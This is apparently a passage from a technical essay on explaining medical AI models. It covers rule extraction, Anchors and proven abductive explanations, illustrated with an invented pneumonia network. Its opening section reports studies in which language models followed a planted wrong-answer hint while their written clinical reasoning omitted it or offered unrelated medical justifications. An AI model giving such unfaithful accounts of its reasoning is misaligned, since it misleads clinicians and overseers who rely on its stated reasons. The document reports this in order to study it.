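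One question concerned a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Its answer changed when the heart defect was removed from the question, but not when the facial features were.

Surprisingly, the share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards. A less worrying explanation is that an easy question may contain several clues to the right answer, so that even a good doctor's answer would not change if one were deleted. Chance may also matter. When the researchers repeated unchanged questions, the answers agreed only 73% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. An answer that varies between repeats may change whatever is deleted, and it is also more likely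 to be wrong. The 23.3% could therefore be too low or too high, but it is far enough below 100% that a clinician should not treat a cited finding as the cause of the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 100 questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers hid the part of the question quoted in a reasoning step, the answer changed for only about 10% of steps. Another experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers planted the cause themselves, by adding a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed it about as often as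 the others. In most cases, a doctor reading the explanation would have seen medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in the questions they gave to models, such as turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever". For the 11 models whose written reasoning they could examine, 72.9% of these changes neither appeared in the reasoning nor altered the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that keeping the answer was usually defensible. Failing to mention the new detail is harder to defend. In one case, the edit changed acute mountain sickness to chronic, but the model still reasoned about the acute form.

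The researchers also deleted or altered steps in the written reasoning and let 14 models continue. Accuracy barely changed for most of them. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not determine the answer, and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did. Decorative reasoning might still help a doctor check an answer against the patient's notes, as a textbook would.

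The models in these three studies are no longer the best available, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. The studies also infer a model's reasons from its outputs alone. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. It found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasons with its internal computation.

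## Rule sets that describe a whole network

Rule extraction derives a list of if-then statements, called a rule set, from a trained network's weights or from its outputs for many patients, rather than from the model's stated reasons. Together, the rules assign a diagnosis to every patient they cover. The rule set is a global explanation, so an auditor could read it before a hospital uses the network on anyone. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on such methods, the first from 1988. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

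There are two main types of method. Decompositional methods derive rules from the network's weights and hidden units (the units between the inputs and the output). Pedagogical methods query the network as a black box and fit rules or a decision tree to its outputs.

### Reading rules from the weights

Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes a simple decompositional method called SUBSET. It treats every unit as either on or off. For each unit, it searches for groups of inputs whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold, and turns each group into a rule.

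The invented pneumonia network has only one unit, so the search is short. An opacity has a weight of 2, a raised marker 1.5 and a fever 1, and the total must exceed 2.75. An opacity and a marker give 3.5, and an opacity and a fever give 3, so either pair is enough. A marker and a fever give only 2.5. SUBSET would therefore produce two rules, "opacity and marker" and "opacity and fever", which together match the network for every patient.

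A complete search soon becomes impossible as inputs are added, because the number of possible groups grows from 8 with three inputs to more than a billion with 30. Shortcuts make the search feasible, but Towell and Shavlik found that the resulting rules were repetitive, hard to interpret and less accurate than the networks.

Their own method, N-of-M, looks for rules of the form "if at least two of these three findings are present". It has four main steps:

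1. Group each unit's inputs by similar weight, and give every input in a group the group's average weight.
2. Remove groups that do not affect whether the unit turns on.
3. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
4. Write one rule for each unit and simplify it where possible.

Their example is a unit with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three inputs (A, C and F) have weights of about 6.1, and the other four have weights of about 1.1. One large weight plus all four small ones comes to 10.5, just below the threshold, while two large weights alone exceed it. The small weights therefore never matter, and the rule is "if two of A, C and F".

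However, averaging can distort a network. Forcing the invented network's three weights into one group would change each to 1.5, so any two findings would total more than 2.75. The resulting rule, "at least two of the three findings", would have only 92% fidelity because it implies "pneumonia" for the 80 patients with a marker and a fever but no opacity. Towell and Shavlik's own setting would have kept the three weights separate.

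In two DNA-reading tasks, N-of-M rules classified new examples at least as well as the networks did. But Towell and Shavlik had built those networks from experts' rules, so each hidden unit started with a name and kept roughly the same meaning during training. The method does not work on ordinary networks, whose hidden units have no names.

Later methods simplified the network first. Kamruzzaman (2010), in *Extracting Symbolic Rules for Medical Diagnosis Problem*, removed connections as long as the network stayed accurate, grouped the hidden units' outputs into a few values and linked those values to the inputs. For breast tumours, this left one hidden unit and three inputs. A tumour was benign if its scores for clump thickness, bare nuclei and mitosis (cell division) were each below a cut-off, and a default rule labelled every other tumour malignant. These two rules correctly classified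 96.3% of 349 test cases.

### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced in the 1990s, ignores the weights altogether. It replaces the recorded diagnoses in the training data with the network's outputs, and then grows a decision tree that predicts those outputs. At each stage, it extends the branch where a further question could improve fidelity most. The priority of branch n is

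f(n) = reach(n) × (1 - fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of patients who arrive at the branch and fidelity(n) is the tree's fidelity for those patients.

For the invented network, a natural first question is whether the patient has an opacity. The network outputs "no pneumonia" for all 640 patients without one, so f = 0.64 × 0 = 0 and that branch is finished. It outputs "pneumonia" for 320 of the 360 patients with an opacity, so f = 0.36 × 0.11 = 0.04. A second question on that branch, whether the patient has a raised marker or a fever, brings the tree's fidelity to 100%.

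Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the remaining patients. TREPAN adds artificial patients, which the network labels, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing each question. However, it draws each of an artificial patient's values separately, so some patients may have combinations of findings that never occur in reality, and part of the tree may describe how the network classifies them.

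Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on the records of 303 people examined for heart disease. The network was right for 84.5% of test patients and the extracted tree for 81.8%. The tree had about 12 questions and matched the network's diagnosis 94.1% of the time (its fidelity), so the two disagreed on roughly 18 of the 303 people. Because TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, a hospital could use it on a closed commercial product if the vendor allowed thousands of queries.

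### REM and breast cancer subtypes

TREPAN's tree does not show what happens inside the network. REM, a more recent decompositional method, works through the hidden layers one at a time. Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, in *REM*, applied it to data from 1,980 breast cancer patients. One of their networks used the activity of 1,004 genes to predict whether a tumour was ductal or lobular, the two most common types. REM starts at the output and works backwards:

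1. Write a rule about the output layer, such as "if the lobular output is high enough, the tumour is lobular".
2. Fit a tree that predicts from the last hidden layer whether this condition holds. The tree gives rules about hidden units.
3. Fit further trees to predict each of those conditions from the layer before, and continue until every condition is about a gene.
4. Along the way, delete impossible rules, such as one that requires an age above 65 and below 46, and remove redundant conditions.

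For this network, REM produced a median of 137 rules with about four conditions each. The rules had 88.4% fidelity and were right for 88.6% of patients, almost the same as the network. However, 1,547 of the 1,694 tumours were ductal, so always answering "ductal" would be right 91.3% of the time. Shams and colleagues accounted for this imbalance during training, which can lower overall accuracy while finding more of the rare lobular tumours. Even so, neither 88% figure shows that the rules capture what separates the two types.

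The results for a second network are more convincing. It predicted whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which helps doctors decide on hormone therapy. The rules were right for 92.1% of patients, just over three points below the network, whereas always answering "yes" would be right for only 76%. Their fidelity was 92.6%. There were 103 rules, with about five conditions each.

Some of the tumour-type rules also agree with known biology. Nearly 80% of the lobular rules that mention the gene CDH1 require its activity to be below some level, and other researchers had already linked low CDH1 activity to lobular tumours. Shams and colleagues consider rule sets of this size easy to audit. A set of 137 rules with nearly 600 conditions may suit a genetics researcher, but it would be far too long to use on a ward.

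### Networks with built-in cut-offs

The trees that REM fits between layers only approximate the network. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) instead modifies the network so that its possible cut-offs are known exactly. The first layer passes each measurement through a staircase function, which converts a continuous range into, for example, 50 steps. Later layers receive the same number for any two values on the same step, so the network's output can change only at the edge of a step. Each edge forms a flat boundary called a hyperplane.

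Fidex builds a rule for one patient. It starts with no conditions and repeatedly adds the cut-off that most increases precision, the share of patients meeting the conditions for whom the network gives the rule's output. It stops when precision on the training data reaches 100% or after a set number of steps. FidexGlo does this for every training patient, ranks the rules by how many patients they cover, and selects from the top until every training patient has a rule. On a standard breast cancer dataset, the best rules were right for 97.3% of test cases and agreed with the network more than 99% of the time.

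A rule's 100% precision may mean little, because the default settings allow a rule that covers only two training patients. A hospital also cannot add a staircase layer to a closed network it has already bought.

*Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this kind that estimates the risk of arm lymphedema, a swelling that can follow radiotherapy for breast cancer. The model has 301 rules, and one patient can meet several. Because doctors and patients might not fully understand the rules, the researchers scored each risk factor by how widely it appeared in them. Body mass index scored highest for the model as a whole. The scores are easier to read than the rules, but they turn the rules back into an attribution and leave out the conditions. The paper does not report the rules' accuracy or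 fidelity.

### The trade between fidelity and length

A simple example shows why a short rule set often leaves cases out. Suppose a network uses two measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs "pneumonia" when their sum exceeds 1. On a graph, its boundary is a diagonal line, but a rule such as "both measurements are above 0.5" covers a rectangle. Suppose also that patients are evenly distributed over the graph and that no rule may cover a patient to whom the network gives "no pneumonia". The best possible set of k such rules then has

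fidelity = 1 - 1/(2(k + 1))

One rule achieves 75%, four achieve 90%, nine achieve 95% and 49 achieve 99%. No finite number achieves 100%.

A network that uses only yes-or-no findings can be described completely, but the description doubles in size with each added finding. Schetinin and Brazhnikov (2000), in *Diagnostic Rule Extraction Using Neural Networks*, printed a small network as a table that doctors could use without a computer to distinguish endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, from lupus. Its eight features gave 256 cells, each with a diagnosis, whereas 20 features would have given over a million. The network was trained on only 18 cases, so at least 238 cells covered combinations absent from the training data. The table's diagnoses still matched those of doctors on more than 120 further cases.

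*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) presents a method that lets the user control the length of the rule set. The method, which shares its name with an older one by Setiono, starts with 100 candidate rule sets. Over 200 generations, it combines and randomly alters them, favouring those that agree best with the network. A second version also favours sets with fewer conditions.

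The table below shows accuracy on three public datasets, with the average number of conditions in brackets. These results exclude the most extreme 10% of cases. The last column shows results for short rules that the same kind of search learned directly from the recorded diagnoses, without a network.

| Data | Network | Long rules from network | Short rules from network | Short rules from records |
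|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 93.8% (73.3) | 96.1% (1.9) | 95.7% (3.5) |
| Heart disease | 88.0% | 87.6% (75.0) | 86.8% (6.5) | 86.9% (7.8) |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.2% (101.2) | 71.6% (13.9) | 70.8% (7.5) |

Shorter rules were slightly less accurate for heart disease but more accurate for the other two, probably because the long sets had fitted quirks of the training data. The breast cancer dataset is easy, since about two conditions are almost enough, and rule sets for harder diagnoses may not shrink so well. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) presents another extraction method and also reports a small loss of accuracy. Four networks were 95.2% to 96.3% accurate, and the rules extracted from them were 93.2% to 94% accurate.

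These figures measure accuracy, which can differ sharply from fidelity. In another test, Kodavanti and colleagues trained the breast cancer network on only the middle 80% of the data. On the extreme cases, the short rules were right 92.5% of the time and the network 75.9%. The rules must have disagreed with the network in at least 16.6% of those cases, so they described it poorly even though they diagnosed the tumours more accurately.

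The researchers also extracted rules without the original patient data, by having the network label randomly generated patients. In one heart disease test, this reduced the rules' accuracy from 90.0% to 83.5%. The researchers suggest that the network's outputs are unreliable for kinds of patients that were rare in its training data, and that the rules copy these unreliable outputs.

### Overlaps, gaps and sharp cut-offs

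A patient may meet the conditions of several rules or of none. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) formally names the problems that can result. A rule set is contradictory if no network could obey all its rules, and "defective" if it leaves more than one output possible for some input. For example, "opacity and fever means pneumonia" and "a normal marker means no pneumonia" contradict each other for a patient with an opacity, a fever and a normal marker. A set containing only the first rule would be defective, because it does not determine the output for anyone without an opacity.

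REM settles conflicts between rules by voting. If a patient meets five ductal rules and three lobular ones, the result is "ductal". A clinician who saw only one of the lobular rules would expect the wrong output. FidexGlo instead checks the network's own output and discards any rules that disagree with it. The remaining rules always match the network, but a clinician can't work out the output from the rules alone. The clinician also loses a possible warning sign, since conflicting rules may indicate a borderline case.

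Many methods add a default diagnosis for patients whom no rule covers. Kamruzzaman's default for breast tumours is "malignant", which is cautious but means that a patient can be diagnosed with cancer only because the tumour didn't meet the conditions for a benign one. NeuroRule's default is the most common diagnosis. For a rare disease, that would be "healthy", so a patient with unusual symptoms could be labelled healthy only because no rule fitted. Giving no diagnosis and referring such patients to a doctor would be safer, although the rule set would then cover fewer people.

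Rules can also impose sharp cutoffs on continuous measurements. Kamruzzaman's rule for diabetes gives a negative result if glucose is at most 0.64 and age is at most 0.69, both on a converted scale. A glucose value of 0.64 can therefore give a negative result and 0.65 a positive one, even if the network's probability barely changes between them. A clinician would also have to convert the cutoffs back into ordinary units.

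*Fuzzy Rule Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) replaces exact cut-offs with words such as "high", which can apply partially. A temperature of 37.9°C might count as high to degree 0.45, and 38.0°C to degree 0.5. This removes the sudden jump at the cut-off, but a doctor needs to know how the system defines "high" to check the rule.

### Why image networks need named concepts

Rules are readable only if their inputs have meaningful names. CheXNet's input has 50,176 pixels, none of which means anything by itself. *Fidex and FidexGlo* extracts rules from networks that recognise handwritten digits and facial expressions, but each condition in the rules tests the brightness of one pixel. The researchers had to mark those pixels on the pictures to make sense of the rules. In an X-ray, the same pixel could show a different part of the lung if the patient stood slightly to the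 left.

Shams and colleagues also doubt that rules about pixels would be informative, and suggest using concepts such as "lung opacity" instead. A model would first detect these concepts in the image, and rules would then link them to a diagnosis. The pathology designs that first predict recognisable tissue features have a similar structure.

The concept detector adds its own errors. Suppose that, regardless of a patient's other findings, it misses 10% of opacities and reports an opacity in 5% of patients who have none. In the invented example, the rule "opacity and either a marker or a fever" would then miss 32 of the 320 patients it should cover, about 23 of whom have pneumonia. It would also wrongly include 17 of the 340 patients who have a marker or a fever but no opacity. These errors would change the output for 49 patients without any change to the rule.

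A doctor can catch some of these errors by looking at the X-ray, which is a major advantage of concepts over pixels. Information that the concepts leave out is harder to notice. For example, the word "opacity" does not describe shape or position, so rules about opacities cannot fully describe a network that also uses shape. Designers can force a network to use only the named concepts, but this may make it less accurate.

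### Learning the rules directly

If the rules themselves are the model, there is no fidelity gap. Cynthia Rudin argued for such models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched a network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, while one that matches imperfectly is wrong for some patients. Rudin adds that complex models are often little or no more accurate than simpler ones when the data consist of well-prepared, meaningful variables.

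A rule list is one model of this kind. The computer goes through the rules in order and applies the first one that fits. An algorithm could learn this list from the 1,000 invented patients without using a network:

1. If there is no opacity, the risk of pneumonia is 15.5%.
2. Otherwise, if there is a raised marker or a fever, the risk is 72.8%.
3. Otherwise, the risk is 32.5%.

Exactly one line applies to each patient, so there are no conflicts or gaps. But the reader has to remember the earlier lines, because the second line applies only to patients with an opacity. With a threshold of 50%, the list gives every patient the same output as the network, so it makes the same 199 errors.

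Learning rules directly from the data does not correct errors in the data either. For example, rules learned from CheXNet's training diagnoses would reproduce the mistakes of the software that extracted those diagnoses. Even accurate records can mislead. Rules learned from the records of pneumonia patients gave those with asthma a lower risk of death.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy this approach loses. Craven and Shavlik's results suggest that the loss can be large. The standard algorithm C4.5 learned a tree directly from the heart disease records that was right for only 71.0% of test patients, 13.5 points below the network. A loss of that size would mean 135 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, which is a strong reason to keep the network. Networks also did better than directly learned trees on the other three datasets.

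The tree that TREPAN extracted from the network was almost 11 points more accurate than the C4.5 tree. A hospital could therefore train a network, extract a tree and use only the tree, in which case the tree's fidelity to the network would no longer matter.

Kodavanti and colleagues found more support for Rudin. They compared models on three datasets, using three cut-offs for which patients counted as extreme. On ordinary patients, short rules learned directly from the records were 0.1 to 4.7 points less accurate than the network. Their accuracy was within one point of that of short rules extracted from the network, so using a network to guide the search made little difference. On extreme patients, the directly learned rules were more accurate than the network in seven of nine comparisons. One likely reason these rules did so much better than the C4.5 tree is that C4.5 chooses one question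 at a time, whereas the newer method compares whole rule sets. The newer heart disease dataset also combines records from several hospitals, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

How much accuracy is lost by using rules instead of a network probably depends mostly on the type of data. For a dozen named findings, the 2026 results suggest trying direct rules first and using a network only if it is clearly better. With 1,004 gene measurements, Shams and colleagues found that a network separated the two tumour types better than a decision tree or a random forest. For X-rays, a rule list can replace only the final step, because another model still has to find the opacity.

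## Rules for a single patient and what they guarantee

A rule set for a whole network has to cover every patient, so it tends to be long or incomplete. A rule for one patient can be short even when the network is complicated, because it only has to describe how the network treats that patient and others who share certain findings. The two main kinds are anchors, which hold with high estimated probability, and abductive explanations, which are proven to hold.

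Two numbers describe any such rule. Rule precision is the share of patients meeting the rule's conditions to whom the network gives the output the rule states. Rule coverage is the share of all patients who meet the conditions. For a rule A that patient x meets,

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A)

coverage(A) = P(z meets A)

where f is the network's output and z is a case drawn at random. Both numbers depend on which collection of cases z comes from.

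An invented patient has an opacity, a raised marker and a fever, and the network outputs "pneumonia" with p = 0.85. The table lists every rule this patient meets, using the 1,000 invented patients as the collection.

| Conditions | Patients | Rule coverage | Rule precision | Have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 32% | 35% |
| Fever | 500 | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| Marker | 400 | 40% | 55% | 59% |
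| Opacity | 360 | 36% | 89% | 68% |
| Marker and fever | 240 | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Opacity and fever | 260 | 26% | 100% | 74% |
| Opacity and marker | 220 | 22% | 100% | 80% |
| All three | 160 | 16% | 100% | 85% |

Neither definition uses the last column. Three rules have perfect precision, but 15% to 26% of the patients who meet them do not have pneumonia.

### How Anchors builds a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, proposed anchors, and the same researchers published the standard algorithm two years later (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*). It treats the network as a black box and works in rounds:

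1. Start with an empty rule, which every case meets. The patient's own findings are the candidate conditions.
2. Add each candidate condition to the current rule, which gives several longer rules.
3. For each of these rules, create perturbed samples. These are altered versions of the patient's data that keep the findings in the rule and change the others. Run the network on them and count how often its output stays the same.
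4. Calculate a lower and an upper confidence bound for each rule's precision. Draw more samples for the leading rule and its closest rival until the bounds separate them well enough.
5. Accept a rule if its lower bound is above the precision target, usually 95%. If several rules qualify, choose the one with the highest coverage. If none does, keep the ten best and start another round.

If the samples match the 1,000 invented patients, "opacity" scores highest in the first round, at 89%, which is below the target. In the second round, "opacity and fever" and "opacity and marker" both reach 100%. Anchors picks "opacity and fever" because it covers 26% of patients instead of 22%, although pneumonia is less common among those patients than among the ones covered by "opacity and marker".

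The algorithm also has an allowed failure rate, usually 5%, which is easy to confuse with the precision target. A precision target of 95% means that up to 5% of the cases meeting the rule may get a different output. The failure rate is the chance that unlucky sampling makes a rule look precise enough when it isn't. If a rule's true precision is exactly 95%, the chance that 59 samples in a row all keep the same output is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So 59 agreeing samples in a row would be enough for one rule tested once. Anchors usually needs more because it compares several rules and checks the results repeatedly.

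Ribeiro and colleagues tested their anchors on new cases from three datasets about income, reoffending and loans. For neural networks with two layers of 50 units, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 96.7%, slightly below the target on one dataset. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 16.6%, so a typical anchor does not apply to most other people. In the 2016 paper, however, two well-chosen anchors together covered 81% of cases for a model that predicted hospital readmission.

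The researchers also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's outputs for new cases or answer "I don't know". After the students saw one anchor, 93% to 100% of their predictions were right, depending on the task. After one explanation from LIME, an attribution method, 58% to 98% were right. Anchors also made the students faster and more willing to answer "I don't know". This is good evidence that anchors help people predict a model, but the study did not test whether they help people notice when a model is wrong.

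Anchors can be slow. The 2018 examples took a few seconds to a few minutes each, but *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that one explanation can take hours in some settings. Its version stores short, general rules from earlier cases, adapts them to similar new cases and adds conditions until the precision is high enough. It was 8.74 times as fast when explaining a language model with 8 billion weights.

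A different problem is that borderline cases can need long rules. In one of the income examples, the model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000. Almost any change to his data changed the output, so his anchor needed nine of a possible twelve conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that users can at least see from such a long rule that the case is close to the boundary. However, a short rule does not show that a case is clear, since "opacity and fever" also fits patients with p = 0.56.

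### One rule, four precisions

A rule's precision can depend as much on the choice of perturbed samples as on the network. The table shows the precision of the rule "opacity" for four sources of the other two findings.

| Source of the marker and fever values | Precision of "opacity" |
|---|---|
| The 360 invented patients with an opacity | 89% |
| Two independent coin flips | 75% |
| Any of the 1,000 patients, with an opacity added | 66% |
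| Patients with an opacity at a hospital where 200 of them, not 40, have no other finding | 62% |

Real software uses methods like those in the second and third rows. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) examines the official Anchors code for text, which replaces each word outside the rule with a meaningless placeholder with probability one half. If the three findings were words in a patient's notes, this would amount to the coin flips. The 2018 paper instead describes substituting similar words. For tables of data, Ribeiro and colleagues originally took whole records at random and overwrote only the inputs in the rule, as in the third row. This gives patients who have an opacity the marker and fever values of patients who don't, although the two groups differ.

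None of the four figures reaches 95%, so Anchors would add another condition in every case. But if another hospital used the same network and had only 10 patients with an opacity and nothing else, the rule "opacity" would match the network's output for 320 of the 330 patients with an opacity, a precision of 97%. Anchors could then stop at "opacity", and the rule would be wrong about the network's output for those 10 patients.

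Images make realistic samples even harder to produce. To explain why a network recognised a beagle, Ribeiro and colleagues kept some patches of the photograph and pasted other pictures over the rest. The network still gave the label "beagle" a probability above 90% for images of beagles under water and one of a beagle with a human body. This reveals something about the network, but on a chest X-ray the same technique would measure precision on images no patient could produce.

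### Rules with a proof

An abductive explanation does not rely on sampling. It is a set of the patient's findings that guarantees the network's output, so every possible case with the same values for those findings gets the same output, whatever its other values are. The set is also minimal, meaning that removing any finding would break the guarantee. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old who weighs 70 kg, is sneezing and has a headache. If a network outputs "flu" for anyone who is sneezing and has a headache, regardless of age and weight, those two symptoms form an abductive explanation, provided that neither is enough alone.

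The standard procedure, which Ignatiev and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2019, starts with all the patient's findings fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For the invented patient with all three findings, it could go as follows:

1. Free the fever. With an opacity and a raised marker, the score z is 1.75 with a fever and 0.75 without one. Both are above zero, so the output cannot change and the fever stays free.
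2. Free the marker as well. With an opacity alone, z is -0.75 and the output changes, so the marker has to stay fixed.
3. Free the opacity instead. Without it, z is at most -0.25 and the output changes, so the opacity has to stay fixed too.

The result is "opacity and marker". A reader can check every combination in this example by hand, but a larger network needs a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of mathematical constraints. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes the usual way to translate a network into these constraints. Each unit's weighted sum becomes an equation. Each unit that replaces negative values with zero also gets a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on or off. A final constraint requires some other diagnosis to score at least as high as the original. The freed findings may change the output if the solver finds a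 solution, but cannot change it if the solver proves that none exists.

Such a proof holds for every hospital and mix of patients, as long as the network stays the same and all inputs stay within the ranges given to the solver. "Opacity and marker" has a precision of 100% under all four kinds of sampling in the table above. Two anchors can apply to the same patient and state different outputs, which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge as a possible problem. Two abductive explanations proved over the full range of inputs cannot conflict this way, because the network gives each patient only one output.

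### Several correct reasons for one output

If the procedure had tried to free the marker first, it would have succeeded and then had to keep the fever, giving "opacity and fever". Both pairs are sufficient and minimal, so neither is the only reason for the output. Two doctors could therefore receive different but correct explanations of the same output for the same patient.

Larger networks can have many more abductive explanations for a single patient. Suppose a network outputs a diagnosis whenever at least five of ten findings are present. A patient with all ten then has 252 abductive explanations, one for each set of five. Explanations for the same patient can also differ in length. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with three inputs in which fixing the second and third is sufficient and minimal, but so is fixing only the first. A minimal explanation therefore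 contains nothing superfluous, but a shorter one may exist.

The choice between these rules often depends on a technical detail. Lopardo and colleagues found that the official Anchors code for text looks for a short rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, and picks one at random if several qualify. For abductive explanations, the choice depends on the order in which features are tested for removal. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, tried three orders on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The average explanation had 153 pixels when they started with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive, and 231 when they went through the image in sequence.

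A doctor therefore cannot conclude that a finding had no influence just because the explanation leaves it out. For the invented patient, listing both abductive explanations would solve this. The list would show that the opacity is indispensable, because it appears in both, and that the marker and the fever can replace each other. A list of 252 explanations would be too long to read in practice.

### The cost of proof

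Proofs take time because each added unit can double the number of on-off patterns. A network with 60 units of the kind described above has up to 2 to the power of 60 patterns, more than a billion billion. Solvers can rule out most of them without testing each one, but checking whether a set of findings is sufficient is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. The procedure also needs a separate check for each input, which means 784 checks for an image with 784 pixels.

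Recent work has reduced the time in four ways. Gomes and colleagues first calculate a range for each unit and call the solver only if the ranges leave the answer open. For the invented patient, freeing the fever gives a score between 0.75 and 1.75, which settles the answer without the solver. In deeper networks, the ranges become too wide because the calculation ignores that several units depend on the same input. In one small example, a unit's calculated range was 0.2 to 1.7, although its true maximum was 1.4. Even then, the ranges can show that some units are always on or always off, so the solver has fewer cases to check.

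Domain slicing, the method of Queiroz and colleagues, splits the range of an input into parts, such as temperatures below and above 38.5°C. Within each part, more units are always on or always off, so the network becomes simpler. The explanation holds only if the solver proves it for every part. Slicing cut computation time by over 40% for deeper networks on some datasets, but for small networks the extra work often took more time than it saved.

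Bassan and colleagues use abstraction and refinement. They merge units that behave similarly to make a much smaller network whose output ranges contain the original network's outputs. Any set of inputs that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If a set is not sufficient for the small network, the method looks for a case that changes the small network's output and tries it on the original. If the original's output changes too, the input has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged units and checks again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds another 10% each time.

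FAME frees many inputs at once. It cannot combine the results of separate checks, because the marker and the fever can each be freed alone but not together. FAME therefore keeps the total drop in the score from all freed inputs within the current diagnosis's lead over the threshold, which is 1.75 points for this patient. Losing the fever would lower the score by 1 point, losing the marker by 1.5 and losing the opacity by 2. FAME first frees the fever, which lowers the score least. The remaining lead of 0.75 is too small to free either of the other inputs, so the result is "opacity and marker", whereas Anchors kept "opacity and fever". In a deep network, FAME calculates only upper limits on these drops, so it may keep inputs that it could have freed.

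The table shows the average time for one explanation. The researchers used different computers, so only the times within a row are comparable.

| Work | Network | Inputs | Allowed change in the free inputs | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes and colleagues | 6 layers of 8 units | 13 measurements | Full range | 0.27 s | 0.32 s |
| Gomes and colleagues | 6 layers of 12 units | 64 pixels | Full range | 19 s | 2.1 s |
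| Gomes and colleagues | 6 layers of 8 units | 784 pixels | Full range | 459 s | 126 s |
| Bassan and colleagues | 7 layers of 200 units | 784 pixels | About 1% | 208 s | 122 s |
| Bassan and colleagues | 2 image-filtering layers and 128 further units | 1,024 pixels | About 1% | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | 2 image-filtering layers and 20 further units | 1,024 pixels | About 1% | 185 s | 138 s, or 7 s without proof of minimality |
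| Boumazouza and colleagues | ResNet-2B, with 7 main layers | 1,024 pixels | About 1% | Did not finish | 32 minutes, without proof of minimality |

The first row is the most encouraging for medicine. For a small network that reads a dozen laboratory values, even the older method could produce a proven rule for each patient in well under a second. We can't expect the same speed for X-ray networks like CheXNet, which is far larger than any network in the table.

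As the fourth column shows, the proofs in the last four rows cover only changes to the free pixels of about 1% of the brightness range, which a radiologist would hardly see, and not every value those pixels could take. The size of the explanation depends heavily on this limit. When Bassan and colleagues raised it from 0.7% to 1.2% for handwritten digits, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels to 219. Another patient's X-ray would almost certainly not match the first in every fixed pixel and come within 1% everywhere else. A proof of this kind therefore describes how the network responds to tiny changes in one image, and it covers practically no other patients.

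Even within these narrow limits, sampling is a poor substitute for proof. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but Bassan and colleagues could prove only 3% to 25% of the pixel sets it selected to be sufficient, depending on the dataset. A user who reads an anchor as "these pixels are enough" would therefore usually be wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anchors was only meant to reach 95% precision on its own samples.

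### From a proven rule to a diagnosis

Suppose a doctor receives the proven rule "opacity and marker" for the patient with all three findings. The reasoning it supports is short:

1. The network outputs "pneumonia" for everyone with an opacity and a raised marker.
2. This patient has an opacity and a raised marker.
3. Therefore, the network outputs "pneumonia" for this patient.

The solver proves the first premise, and the X-ray and blood test support the second. The conclusion follows, but the doctor already knew it from the output on the screen. To conclude that the patient has pneumonia, the doctor also needs the premise that people with an opacity and a raised marker have pneumonia. This is false for 43 of the 220 invented patients who meet the rule. The solver cannot prove this premise, because its constraints contain the network's weights and the permitted inputs but no diagnoses. The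 constraints also contain nothing about what caused the opacity or whether an antibiotic would help, so conclusions about either need further premises.

With an anchor, the first premise is weaker too, and becomes "the network outputs 'pneumonia' for at least 95% of the perturbed samples with these findings, unless the sampling was unlucky". With a proof that allows only 1% changes, the premise applies to almost nobody except the patient.

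Leaving a finding out of a rule can also hide medical information. Among the invented patients with an opacity and a raised marker, 85% of those with a fever have pneumonia, compared with 68% of those without. A doctor who took the rule to mean that fever didn't matter would ignore useful evidence about the disease.

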